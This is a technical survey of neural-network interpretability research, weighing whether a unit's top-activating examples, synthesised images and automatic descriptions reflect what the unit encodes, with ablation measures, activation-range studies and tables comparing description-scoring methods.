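BERT rescales each position separately, which makes the axes slightly special, but far less so than the cut-off at zero does. We should therefore expect these positions to behave much like random directions. The BERT result is strong evidence against trusting a common theme, but weak evidence about units with their own nonlinear function.

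Language models also have units of that kind, in their MLP layers, and the nonlinear function doesn't guarantee that they are easy to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examined randomly chosen MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Manual inspection of 50 neurons found that they typically activated in several unrelated contexts. The neurons were also less interpretable on average than the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. The nonlinear function makes it possible for units to align with concepts, and the AlexNet results show that they sometimes do, but this has to be measured in each model.

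### Random comparisons in newer language models

Recent work has applied the random control, earlier used on units, to sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions nearly matched the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting a concept from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and they scored slightly higher on editing the model through the latents (0.73 against 0.72).

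The logic is the same as in the 2013 experiment, but with scores instead of impressions. If random directions score almost as well as trained ones, a good score can't show that training found directions with a special meaning. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are insufficient to show this, which is a narrower claim than saying the latents are meaningless. A better measure might still distinguish trained directions from random ones.

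Another control is to train the autoencoder as usual, but on a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders fitted to such models can have explanation scores close to those for trained models. These scores measure how well an automatically written description of a latent matches its activations. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so any pattern in the latents must come from the text and the simple computation that random weights perform. A description can therefore be accurate about when a latent is active without revealing anything the model has learned.

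Neither study repeats the four-corpora test. A direct repeat would collect top examples from several corpora for units with a nonlinear activation function in a current model, then check whether each unit's themes agree across corpora.

### Changing the display without changing the behaviour

A common theme in a unit's top examples would be more reliable evidence of what the unit encodes if the theme could change only when the network's behaviour changed. Researchers have tested this by deliberately altering networks, and found that the top examples are only weakly related to the network's behaviour.

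Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, altered an AlexNet to replace almost all the top pictures for units in its fifth convolutional layer, usually with pictures that had different themes. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, they put pictures of goldfish among the top ten for many of the units. They found little sign that the old themes had moved to other units.

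The units did change, however. Nanfack and colleagues compared how each unit ranked a large set of pictures before and after, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.53, which means about three quarters of all pairs of pictures stayed in the same order. A unit's top examples can't change unless some of its responses do, so the experiment shows only that a network can keep its outputs while its units' top examples change.

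Top examples can mislead someone who uses them to inspect a network for bias. Nanfack and colleagues almost doubled the balance between men and women in the top 30 pictures for one unit of an altered AlexNet, but measures of bias in the network's predictions stayed nearly the same. An inspector who saw only the pictures would have thought the network had become fairer.

Synthesised images are no more reliable than top photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified an image classifier so that the images synthesised for its output units were ones they had chosen, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ordinary photographs went from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the synthesised images for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A unit's synthesised image may also not match its top photographs.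 When Nanfack and colleagues replaced a unit's top photographs, its synthesised image hardly changed, and one such image still suggested cats although most of the unit's top photographs now showed goldfish.

A unit's label can change even when the network does not. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, altered only the reference dataset. Random noise too slight to matter to a human viewer changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers of a scene classifier. Deliberate changes to fewer than 10% of the pictures changed the labels of more than 80% of units, and in one example a unit's label changed from buses to beds. The 28% figure is more relevant to ordinary research, where nobody is trying to deceive. Some of the label changes may be minor, because a method that keeps only the best match can switch between two concepts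 with nearly equal scores.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified network. They synthesised an image for each output class, such as cats, and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for the synthesised cat image were about as different from those for cat photographs as from those for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity to cat photographs rose only in the last third. The synthesised image therefore activates the cat unit largely through different processing from photographs of cats, so it is a poor guide to how the network recognises cats.

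In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) found something similar in BERT. They synthesised inputs for 924 neurons and also tried every word in BERT's vocabulary. The best real word produced only about 3% of the activation that the synthesised input did. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the synthesised input was not the word that activated the neuron most. They take this as a reason to distrust neuron names based on words. But their synthesised inputs lie far from any real word, so the low percentage may reflect how BERT responds to inputs it never receives more than how it handles language.

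Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on predicting a unit's activations from its extremes. Given the inputs that produce the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, guessing the midpoint for every other input gives an error of at most $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. For neural networks in general, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, because there is always another function with the same extremes that behaves differently on the other inputs. For example, two units could both respond most to the same golden retriever, while one ignores cats and the other responds to them almost as strongly as to the dog.

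This result concerns what can be guaranteed, and a typical trained unit may be far easier to interpret than the worst case, as the viewers' success in the experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggests. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using synthesised images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking any interpretation on more than one dataset.

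## What do units respond to below their strongest activations?

Researchers have tested whether a unit's weaker activations affect the network by removing units and recording which inputs this affected. They have also tested whether the weaker activations have the same cause as the strong ones by sorting inputs by activation and examining those further down the list.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top inputs

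Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* by ablation. They replaced the activation of one unit in ResNet-50, an image classifier, with zero, and recorded how the network's predictions changed on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection labelled with 1,000 classes. They repeated this for each unit in turn. The impact of unit $k$ on an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$ is

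$$I_k(x,y) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}.$$

The numerator of the first term is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the unit, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of images the intact network classifies correctly. The second term is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss. The loss rises as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. A positive impact means the unit helps with that image.

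They then ranked the $N$ images from the highest activation to the lowest, using the average over each activation map, and defined Top Impact as the share of the total effect that falls on the top fraction $\beta$ of images:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)}, y_{(i)})|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |I_k(x_j, y_j)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal $\beta$. On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.258% of a unit's effect on the output, the top 100 for 1.522%, the top tenth for 31.4% and the top half for 77.5%. Some automatic labelling methods use only a unit's top 15 or 100 images, so their labels are based on images that account for less than 2% of its effect.

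Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as distributed "quite evenly across all inputs", which is too strong. The top 100 images are 0.2% of the dataset, and each counts about 7.6 times as much as an average image. Subtracting each of Oikarinen and Weng's figures from the next gives the effect per image in each part of the ranking.

| Rank of the image by activation | Share of all images | Share of the total effect | Effect per image (average = 1) | Same, first layer only | Same, layer 4 only |
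|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| 16–100 | 0.17% | 1.3% | 7.4 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| 101–1,000 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.8 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 1,001–5,000 | 8% | 21% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 5,001–25,000 | 40% | 46% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25,001–50,000 | 50% | 23% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The effect is spread "quite evenly" across images in the first layer, where the top tenth accounts for 12% of it, but not in layer 4, the deepest group of layers, where the top tenth accounts for 39% and the bottom half only 15%. Layer 4 is also where units are most often named after objects.

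Even after this correction, the top examples are too few to rely on. At ten times the average weight, 15 images out of 50,000 still add up to very little. A perfect explanation of a layer 4 unit's response to its top 5,000 images would leave 61% of the unit's effect unexplained, and most of that 61% comes from images in the upper half of the ranking.

### What the measure counts as an effect

Setting an activation to zero (zero ablation) changes nothing if it was already zero, so images at the bottom of the ranking have a small effect partly because of the method. Another common method, mean ablation, replaces the activation with the unit's mean. Suppose that mean is 1. Zero ablation removes 8 from an activation of 8 and leaves an activation of 0 unchanged. Mean ablation removes 7 from the first and adds 1 to the second. With mean ablation, the total effect would therefore probably look more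 spread out, with the lowest-ranked images accounting for more of it. Mean ablation may be the better choice if later layers use the fact that a unit is silent.

Using absolute values also makes the effect look more spread out, because helpful and harmful changes add up instead of cancelling. If a unit lowers the loss by 10 on each of its top 10 images, and on 990 others raises it by 1 as often as it lowers it by 1, the top 10 account for only 9% of the absolute effect (100 out of 1,090) but nearly all of the unit's net benefit. Top Impact is the right measure for predicting everything that would change if the unit were removed, but it is less suitable for finding out what training fitted the unit to do.

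Changed predictions can also have a disproportionate influence. If the network classifies 40,000 images correctly and its total loss is 50,000, one changed prediction counts as much as a change in loss of 1.25, which is equivalent to the probability of the correct class falling by a factor of 3.5. But when the network assigns an image almost equal probabilities of being a wolf or a husky, a tiny change in any unit can change the prediction. Such images can appear anywhere in a unit's ranking, and their changed predictions depend more on how close the decision was than on the unit.

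The middle of the ranking may still be important, but the percentages measure only how much removing a unit disturbs the network. We need other evidence to learn what the unit responds to in that range.

### Snow, dogs and birds

For a few units in layer 4, Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to the highest activation into eight equal steps and plotted which classes appeared at each step. Neuron 136, the snow and dog unit mentioned earlier, had skis and snowmobiles among its top classes. Neuron 140 responded to birds across its range, but to different kinds at different levels. A researcher who looked only at top examples would miss neuron 136's response to dogs, but would give neuron 140 a name that was roughly right, though too narrow.

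However, roughly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so about 12% of the images at any step would show dogs even if the unit ignored them. Only a share above this level would be evidence that the unit responds to dogs. Its responses to dogs and snow may also be less separate than they look, since ImageNet includes sled dogs, which people often photograph in snow. A fair test would show the unit dogs indoors and on grass and check whether the moderate activations remain.

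A unit's mid-range activations can also reveal a feature that its strongest activations don't. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* gives an example from a small network trained to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of its training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images that most strongly activated the "square" output were all large squares, in no particular position. Of six images sampled from those for which that output was near zero, three were other shapes on the left, the position the network had learned to associate with squares.

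Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the influence of position either, because this amount of bias slightly improved the network's results on unbiased test images. Six images per group is a tiny sample, and it helped that the researchers knew which bias to look for. Still, the example shows why a learned association might not be visible in the strongest activations. A large, clear square activates the output strongly wherever it is, so its position makes a visible difference only when the shape is smaller or less clear.

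### Five ranges of activation

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco studied many more units in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, all from the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller network trained to classify scenes. They used a clustering algorithm to split each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three labelled concepts, such as "street OR road", whose regions best overlapped the positions where the unit's activation fell in that range.

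The lowest range usually had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same labels kept appearing for different units. La Rosa and colleagues therefore applied the method to untrained networks, and found labels of this kind in every range. They concluded that the search returns these labels by default when activations don't follow any particular concept, so the labels don't show that weak activations detect colours. They called ranges with these labels unspecialised.

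| Range of activations | Unspecialised, ResNet18 | Unspecialised, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

DenseNet161 helps to explain the pattern, because the layer examined in it can produce negative activations. Activations in the middle range, which is closest to zero, are unspecialised, while strongly negative ones are nearly always specialised. Responses are therefore uninformative because they are close to zero, and low rank alone is a poor guide. A method that uses only the highest activations would miss the specialised responses at the negative end.

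Between the defaults and the extremes, La Rosa and colleagues describe "progressive specialisation", in which lower activations match general concepts such as "building" or "sky" and higher ones match more specific objects. Unit 455, for example, recognised streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units matched unrelated concepts in different ranges, as unit 368 did with windmills, closets and amusement parks. When they inspected 128 units by hand, they judged that about 15% matched related concepts in every range. The other 85% included some unrelated concepts, compared with 31% in earlier work that considered only the highest activations. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since five labels per unit give more chances of a mismatch than one, and La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective.

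Part of the progressive specialisation may also come from the method. Lower activations often covered the area around the object that the higher ones covered. Methods of this kind enlarge each activation map by interpolation, as Network Dissection does. If one position has an activation of 8 and the next has 0, the enlarged map contains 6, 4 and 2 in between, even if the unit never produces those values. Interpolation therefore inevitably creates a band of moderate activations around every strong one, and this band tends to overlap with whatever usually surrounds the object, such as the sky around a building.

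La Rosa and colleagues also tested whether the network uses each range of activations. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking any of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. They presumably masked a range in many units at once, since masking one unit would rarely change so many predictions. They conclude from the similar figures that the full spectrum of activations affects decisions. But masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, about as many as masking the much larger ranges further down. Each strong activation therefore has far more effect than a weaker one, which agrees with the Top Impact figures. The weaker activations have a comparable total effect because there are many more of them.

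### Ranges in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for something similar in several language models, including GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Their concepts were categories of labelled texts, such as news about sport or business. Each unit's activations for all the texts in a category mostly formed a bell curve. For the units most closely associated with a category, the curves for different categories had different centres and overlapped only partly. The curves overlapped more for units in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking by association.

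In Llama unit 2587, texts near the centre of the activation curve for business were about shares and earnings. Texts at the upper edge were about business software and chip designers, while texts at the lower edge mentioned Hong Kong and the war in Iraq. The unit's activation carries information about the topic at every level, so its top examples would show only what it responds to at the high end of its range.

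To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues assigned each category the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma],$$

where $\mu$ is the unit's mean activation for that category and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. They then set activations to zero only when they fell inside this range, and compared the result with setting the same units to zero for every input. In the Llama model, with 30% of a layer's units masked, both methods lowered accuracy on the target news topic by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when they masked whole units and 48 when they masked ranges. GPT-2 had smaller side effects, of 16 and 6 points. Masking ranges also did less damage to the Llama model's ability to predict ordinary text.

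This shows that some of the activations outside a category's range are useful for other things. It is weaker evidence that each concept has a range of its own. The range extends 2.5 standard deviations on each side, so if another category has the same spread and its centre is two standard deviations away, 69% of its activations will also fall inside. Overlap on that scale might explain the 48-point drop on the other topics. Masking a range also alters fewer activations than masking a whole unit, so it should do less damage wherever the range lies. A comparison with an equally large range chosen at random would show how much the choice of range matters.

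Like the BERT neurons discussed earlier, these units have no nonlinear function of their own. Each one sums many small contributions, which tends to produce a bell curve whatever the unit encodes. A random direction might well show the same pattern.

### Asking people to judge less extreme images

A person who understands a unit should be able to predict its response to images that are not among its top examples. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict the responses of randomly chosen units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that produced its lowest activations, then decided which of two new images would activate it more strongly. For each network and type of example, 63 people completed 40 trials each, giving 30 answers per unit. Across all nine networks, 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

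The 80% accuracy mentioned earlier came from the standard version, in which the new images were nearly as extreme as the examples. After the sharp drop at the 99th percentile, accuracy kept falling when Zimmermann and colleagues tested the same two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images with captions, at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Each time, the other image came from an equally moderate level at the low end. When the examples were synthesised images, people were already close to guessing at the 99th percentile. If people found a unit easy in the standard version, they did not necessarily still understand it in the harder ones.

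The first step, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe as a small change, is small in percentiles but large in rank. Each unit's examples came from its top 180 images, and the easy test images were the next 20. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so the 99th percentile is roughly rank 12,800. Images ranked even lower account for much of a unit's effect. In the Top Impact results for ResNet-50, images between the top 2% and the middle of the ranking account for 67% of the total.

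The drop may occur because moderate activations have different causes from strong ones, as with neuron 136, or because the two test images became more alike. Suppose a unit measures only how much grass an image contains. In the easy version, people might compare a meadow with a kitchen. In the hard version, they might compare a street with a few trees and a car park with some weeds, and they would make more mistakes even though "grass" describes the unit correctly in both versions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both probably contribute. It does show that people predict a unit's ordinary behaviour poorly after seeing its extremes.

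### Units that follow one property

Some units respond weakly to poorer examples of what they respond to strongly. The best-studied are the curve detectors in GoogLeNet, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues described in *Curve Detectors* (2020). Each responds to curved lines and prefers curves that face in a particular direction. Cammarata and colleagues examined photographs from across the range of activations, and also drew artificial curves to change one property at a time. As they rotated a curve away from a unit's preferred direction, the unit's activation fell gradually, while the activation of another unit with a neighbouring preference rose. In photographs, strong activations came from clear curves and moderate ones often from imperfect curves. The connection with curves became weak only at low activations.

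Someone who named a curve detector from its top examples would be right about much of its range, so these units are good evidence that top examples are not always misleading. Testing with artificial curves makes this evidence stronger than photographs alone would, because it rules out responses to other things that happen to appear alongside curves. But curve detectors are simple units from a fairly early part of the network, and the property they respond to has a natural scale, since a line can be slightly less curved or turned by ten degrees. It is much less clear what the equivalent scale would be for an object such as a snowmobile.

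Some deeper units may respond to a graded property that has no obvious name. When Oikarinen and Weng described one layer 4 unit using only ImageNet's class names and broader categories, the description included coral reefs and digital clocks, which seem unrelated. When they allowed a larger vocabulary, the list began with "fluorescent" and also included "darkness". Perhaps the unit responds to things that glow against a dark background, such as aquariums and clocks. A unit can therefore seem to respond to different things at different activation levels because the available labels split a single property into separate categories.

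### Noise, and running out of examples

Weak responses might be noise, meaning accidental contributions that later layers don't use. This is largely true of responses near zero, since the labels for the lowest activation range match those from untrained networks, and the half of images that activate a unit least account for less than a quarter of its effect.

Interference is a much less convincing explanation for moderate activations. In ResNet18, La Rosa and colleagues found default labels for only 1% of units in the third activation range and for none in the fourth, although both ranges are still below the highest activations. Moderate activations also have a large effect on the output, but Top Impact can't show whether that effect is useful because the measure discards the sign. Adding up the signed impacts in each part of the ranking would help. If moderate activations were interference,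 their helpful and harmful effects should roughly cancel, but if they had a real second role, they should have a net benefit.

Datasets can also contain too few examples of what a unit detects. The ImageNet images that Oikarinen and Weng used include only 50 per class, so even a perfect detector for one class must have images of other classes from rank 51 onwards. In a dataset of 50,000 images with 50 per class, the detector's top 0.1% would all be images of its class, but 450 of the 500 images in its top 1% would be of other classes. Those 450 would not match even a perfect description of the unit, although the unit might not respond to any of them. This may explain part of the earlier result from *CLIP-Dissect*, where descriptions fitted wider samples of images less well.

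The size of the activation is therefore more informative than the rank. If a unit's activation drops to almost nothing once images of its main concept run out, the remaining images reveal little about it. If the activation is still substantial and those images share a theme more often than randomly chosen ones do, the unit is responding to something else. Oikarinen and Weng's charts for neurons 136 and 140 partly address this because they divide the range by activation instead of by rank. But the highest steps contain far fewer images than the lowest, so the charts are least reliable for the strongest activations, which are the ones most researchers look at.

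## Can a description cover a unit's whole range of responses?

A unit that responds most strongly to snow and moderately to dogs needs a description that mentions both, and preferably the relative strength of the two responses. One way to test a description is to see whether someone who has only the description and a new photograph can predict roughly whether the unit's activity will be high, moderate or zero. This test uses every input in a dataset instead of just the top examples.

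### Simulating a unit from its description

In the first step, which researchers call simulation, a person or a second model reads the description and predicts an activation $s_i$ for each input $x_i$. For a description that consists of one concept, the prediction is usually just the probability that the input contains the concept. The second step compares the predictions for all $N$ inputs with the unit's real activations $a_i$, using the Pearson correlation:

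$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the means, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviations. The score is 1 if plotting the predictions against the activations gives a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Scale doesn't matter, so predictions between 0 and 1 can score perfectly against activations that run up to 10.

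Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs. A unit's activation is 10 for 10 photographs of ski slopes, 4 for 190 photographs of dogs, and 0 for the other 800, which include 40 snowy streets and gardens. The label "snow" fits all ten top examples. But the unit ignores four fifths of the snowy photographs, and 95% of the photographs that activate it show no snow. The activations have a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 1.82. The label, which is 1 for snow and 0 otherwise, has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.218. The average product of the two is 0.1, so

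$$\rho = \frac{0.1 - 0.05 \times 0.86}{1.82 \times 0.218} \approx 0.14.$$

The more precise label "ski slope" scores 0.51. "Dog" scores 0.84, although it fits none of the top ten.

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the unit's activations that the description accounts for, with its predictions scaled for the best fit. "Snow" accounts for 2% and "dog" for 70%.

However, a few very large activations can dominate the correlation. If the unit's activation for ski slopes were 40 instead of 10, "ski slope" would score 0.93 and "dog" only 0.33, even though the unit would still respond to 19 times as many dogs as ski slopes. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a description covers the moderate activations, particularly for a unit with a long tail.

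### Why top examples test only one side of the match

A description can be too narrow and leave out things that activate the unit, or too broad and include things that don't. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a language model component that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Describing it as "the word stop" would be too broad, and "stop after don't" would be too narrow.

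Asking people whether a description fits the top examples measures how often the described concept is present when the unit is strongly active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this is only recall, one of the two standard measures of a classifier. The other, precision, is how often the unit is active when the concept is present. They illustrate the difference with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that activates on pets.

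| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because all the pictures that activate the unit show animals. Raters who saw only those three pictures would accept either description. Precision gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same score, so it can't detect a description that is too narrow. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU, so the IoU score in Network Dissection is a better test of a description than the human ratings that accompanied it, despite the score's strict threshold.

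Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for any measure of a description's quality. In the first, they took the best label for a unit and removed it from a random half of the inputs that had it. In the second, they added the label to an equal number of randomly chosen wrong inputs. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests. They tried 18 measures on units from image and language models, and counted a measure as passing if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. Recall never fell when they added the label to wrong inputs. Only correlation, IoU and three other measures passed.

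They also tested the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as the output unit for a particular class. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall. This result supports correlation as a general measure, but a unit with a known function usually has one correct label, so it is weaker evidence for using correlation on hidden units that respond to several things at different strengths.

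### Descriptions written by a language model

In the best-known use of simulation, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the MLP units of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and selected the five with the highest activations for each unit. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the activation for every token and wrote a short description of the unit. A language model given only this description then predicted the unit's activation for each token in other excerpts. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

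According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 described all 307,200 units, and over 1,000 of the descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that a description accounts for most of a unit's "top-activating behavior", which is narrower than its whole range. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the scores as generally low and lower still in deeper layers, with more encouraging results for samples that included top excerpts.

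Half of the text in those samples came from the unit's top excerpts and half was random. The mixture makes sense for units that are rarely active, because a small random sample might contain no activations. However, it can greatly inflate a score. In the example with ski slopes and dogs, such a sample might contain the ten ski slopes and ten random photographs, which would typically include two dogs and no snow. The correlation for "snow" would then be 0.97, compared with 0.14 over all 1,000 photographs.

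A small random sample contains few of the inputs that would expose a description as too broad. If a concept is present in one input in 1,000, a label that covers twice as many inputs as it should includes only one wrong input in 1,000. A random sample of 25 would miss all of these wrong inputs more than 97% of the time. When Oikarinen and colleagues applied correlation to 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, adding wrong inputs to the label lowered the score for only 60% of real units. On units with known functions, correlation's result fell from 0.88 to 0.66, about the same as recall's.

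*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's units more strictly, by checking whether each unit activated on all text that referred to the described concept and on no other text. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. These error rates are consistent with the scores of 0.8, because a description can correctly predict which tokens in a top excerpt will activate a unit and still be wrong about when the unit is active in ordinary text.

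### Adding concepts to the description

The simplest way to cover more of a unit's behaviour is to allow descriptions with more than one concept. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection in 2020 to logical combinations such as "cat OR dog". In the example, "ski slope OR dog" would score 0.95. But their method still searched for the combination that best matched a unit's highest activations, so it could describe a mixture of concepts there and miss a different mixture at lower activations.

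The clustered method of La Rosa and colleagues, discussed earlier, also covers lower activations, but its descriptions can be long, since five ranges with three concepts each give up to 15 concepts.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of a few concepts:

$$s(x) = w_1\,P(t_1 \mid x) + w_2\,P(t_2 \mid x) + \dots + w_m\,P(t_m \mid x)$$

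Each $P(t_j \mid x)$ is the probability that the input contains concept $t_j$, and each $w_j$ is a weight learned from the unit's activations. A description of 10 × "ski slope" + 4 × "dog" would predict every activation in the example perfectly. The method can take its concepts from a dataset's class labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. With SigLIP, the method can use a much larger vocabulary and needs no hand-labeled pictures.

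Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, compared these methods on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B-16, a transformer (the type of network most language models use) that also classifies ImageNet images. They also tested *CLIP-Dissect*, which gives each unit one label, and INVERT, which chooses the class labels that best separate images with high activations from those with low ones. They used SigLIP to label the concepts in 10,000 test images, and the score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

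| Method | Form of the description | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | One concept | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Mu and Andreas | Combination of three concepts | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Clustered | One concept for each of five ranges | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| Clustered | Three concepts for each of five ranges | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | One concept | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | One concept | 0.187 | 0.134 |
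| INVERT | Combination of three concepts | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Linear, with SigLIP | One concept | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear, with SigLIP | Weighted sum (average of 4.7 concepts for ResNet-50, 1.8 for ViT-B-16) | 0.377 | 0.349 |

The weighted sums scored about twice as high as *CLIP-Dissect* in both networks. In ResNet-50, using an average of 4.7 concepts instead of one raised the linear score from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that many of these units respond to several things. Extra concepts don't always help, however, and INVERT did worse in ViT-B-16 with three concepts than with one.

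Describing separate ranges did not by itself raise the score. In ResNet-50, the clustered method scored lower with one concept for each of five ranges than Network Dissection did with one concept in total. With 15 concepts, it scored only slightly higher than the combinations of three. The vocabulary may be one reason, because all three methods take their concepts from Broden. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, notes that Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, which are needed for the later layers of an ImageNet classifier.

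The way the study converted ranges into predictions may also have lowered the clustered method's scores. For each image, the study added up the midpoints of all the ranges whose descriptions matched. If the lowest range has a midpoint of 1 and the highest a midpoint of 9, an image that matches both gets a prediction of 10. Such overlaps are likely because the default colour labels in the lowest range fit so many photographs. The method also finds its labels by comparing regions within images, while the test in ResNet-50 used one average activation per image. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence against units responding to different things in different ranges, though they do show that describing each range separately does not guarantee good predictions across the whole range.

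The linear method had an advantage in this test because SigLIP supplied the labels used both to fit its descriptions and to score them. A version that learned from ImageNet's own labels scored 0.179 in ResNet-50 with one concept, slightly below *CLIP-Dissect*. That version also had fewer concepts to choose from, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from sharing a labelling model and how much from the larger vocabulary. In ViT-B-16, the same version scored 0.270, well ahead of every method that didn't use a weighted sum.

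Even the best result leaves most of the variation in a unit's activations unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of that variation, and a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4%.

### Asking people about more than the top images

*Beyond Top Activations* also replaced SigLIP's judgements with human ones. The study used one-concept descriptions from five methods for 100 random units from each network, or 1,000 pairs of units and descriptions. The methods were the linear method, *CLIP-Dissect*, INVERT and two that use large language models, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) and MAIA. DnD writes a description from the top images, while MAIA can also generate or edit images to test possible descriptions. Paid workers saw a description with 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept.

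Labelling all 50,000 images would have cost about $600 for each pair. A small random sample would be cheap, but if only 50 of the images contain a concept, a sample of 180 will usually contain none of them. The study therefore used importance sampling, which chooses some images more often than others and then corrects for it. Ideally, the chance of choosing an image is proportional to its contribution to the correlation:

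$$q(x_i) \propto \left|\frac{a_i-\bar a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}\right|$$

Here $c_i$ records whether the concept is present. This is unknown until the workers have looked at the image, so the sampling used SigLIP's guess, with a fifth of the probability spread equally over all images in case the guess was wrong. An image with ten times the normal chance of selection counts a tenth as much in the average. With this correction, 180 images per pair were enough for a useful estimate.

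Workers' mistakes were a more serious problem. They were wrong about 23% of the time, so for a rare concept, most of the images they selected would not contain it. Three workers rated each image, and the study combined their answers with a prior probability that the concept was present. If the prior is 5%, an image selected by two of the three workers has a 15% chance of containing the concept, and one selected by all three has a 66% chance, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both.

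The study calculated the results with two different priors. One was SigLIP's estimate for each image, and the other was a fixed 5%, which leaves the judgement to the workers. These are the average correlations across the two networks:

| Method | SigLIP prior | Fixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with SigLIP | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 |
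| DnD | 0.10 | 0.09 |

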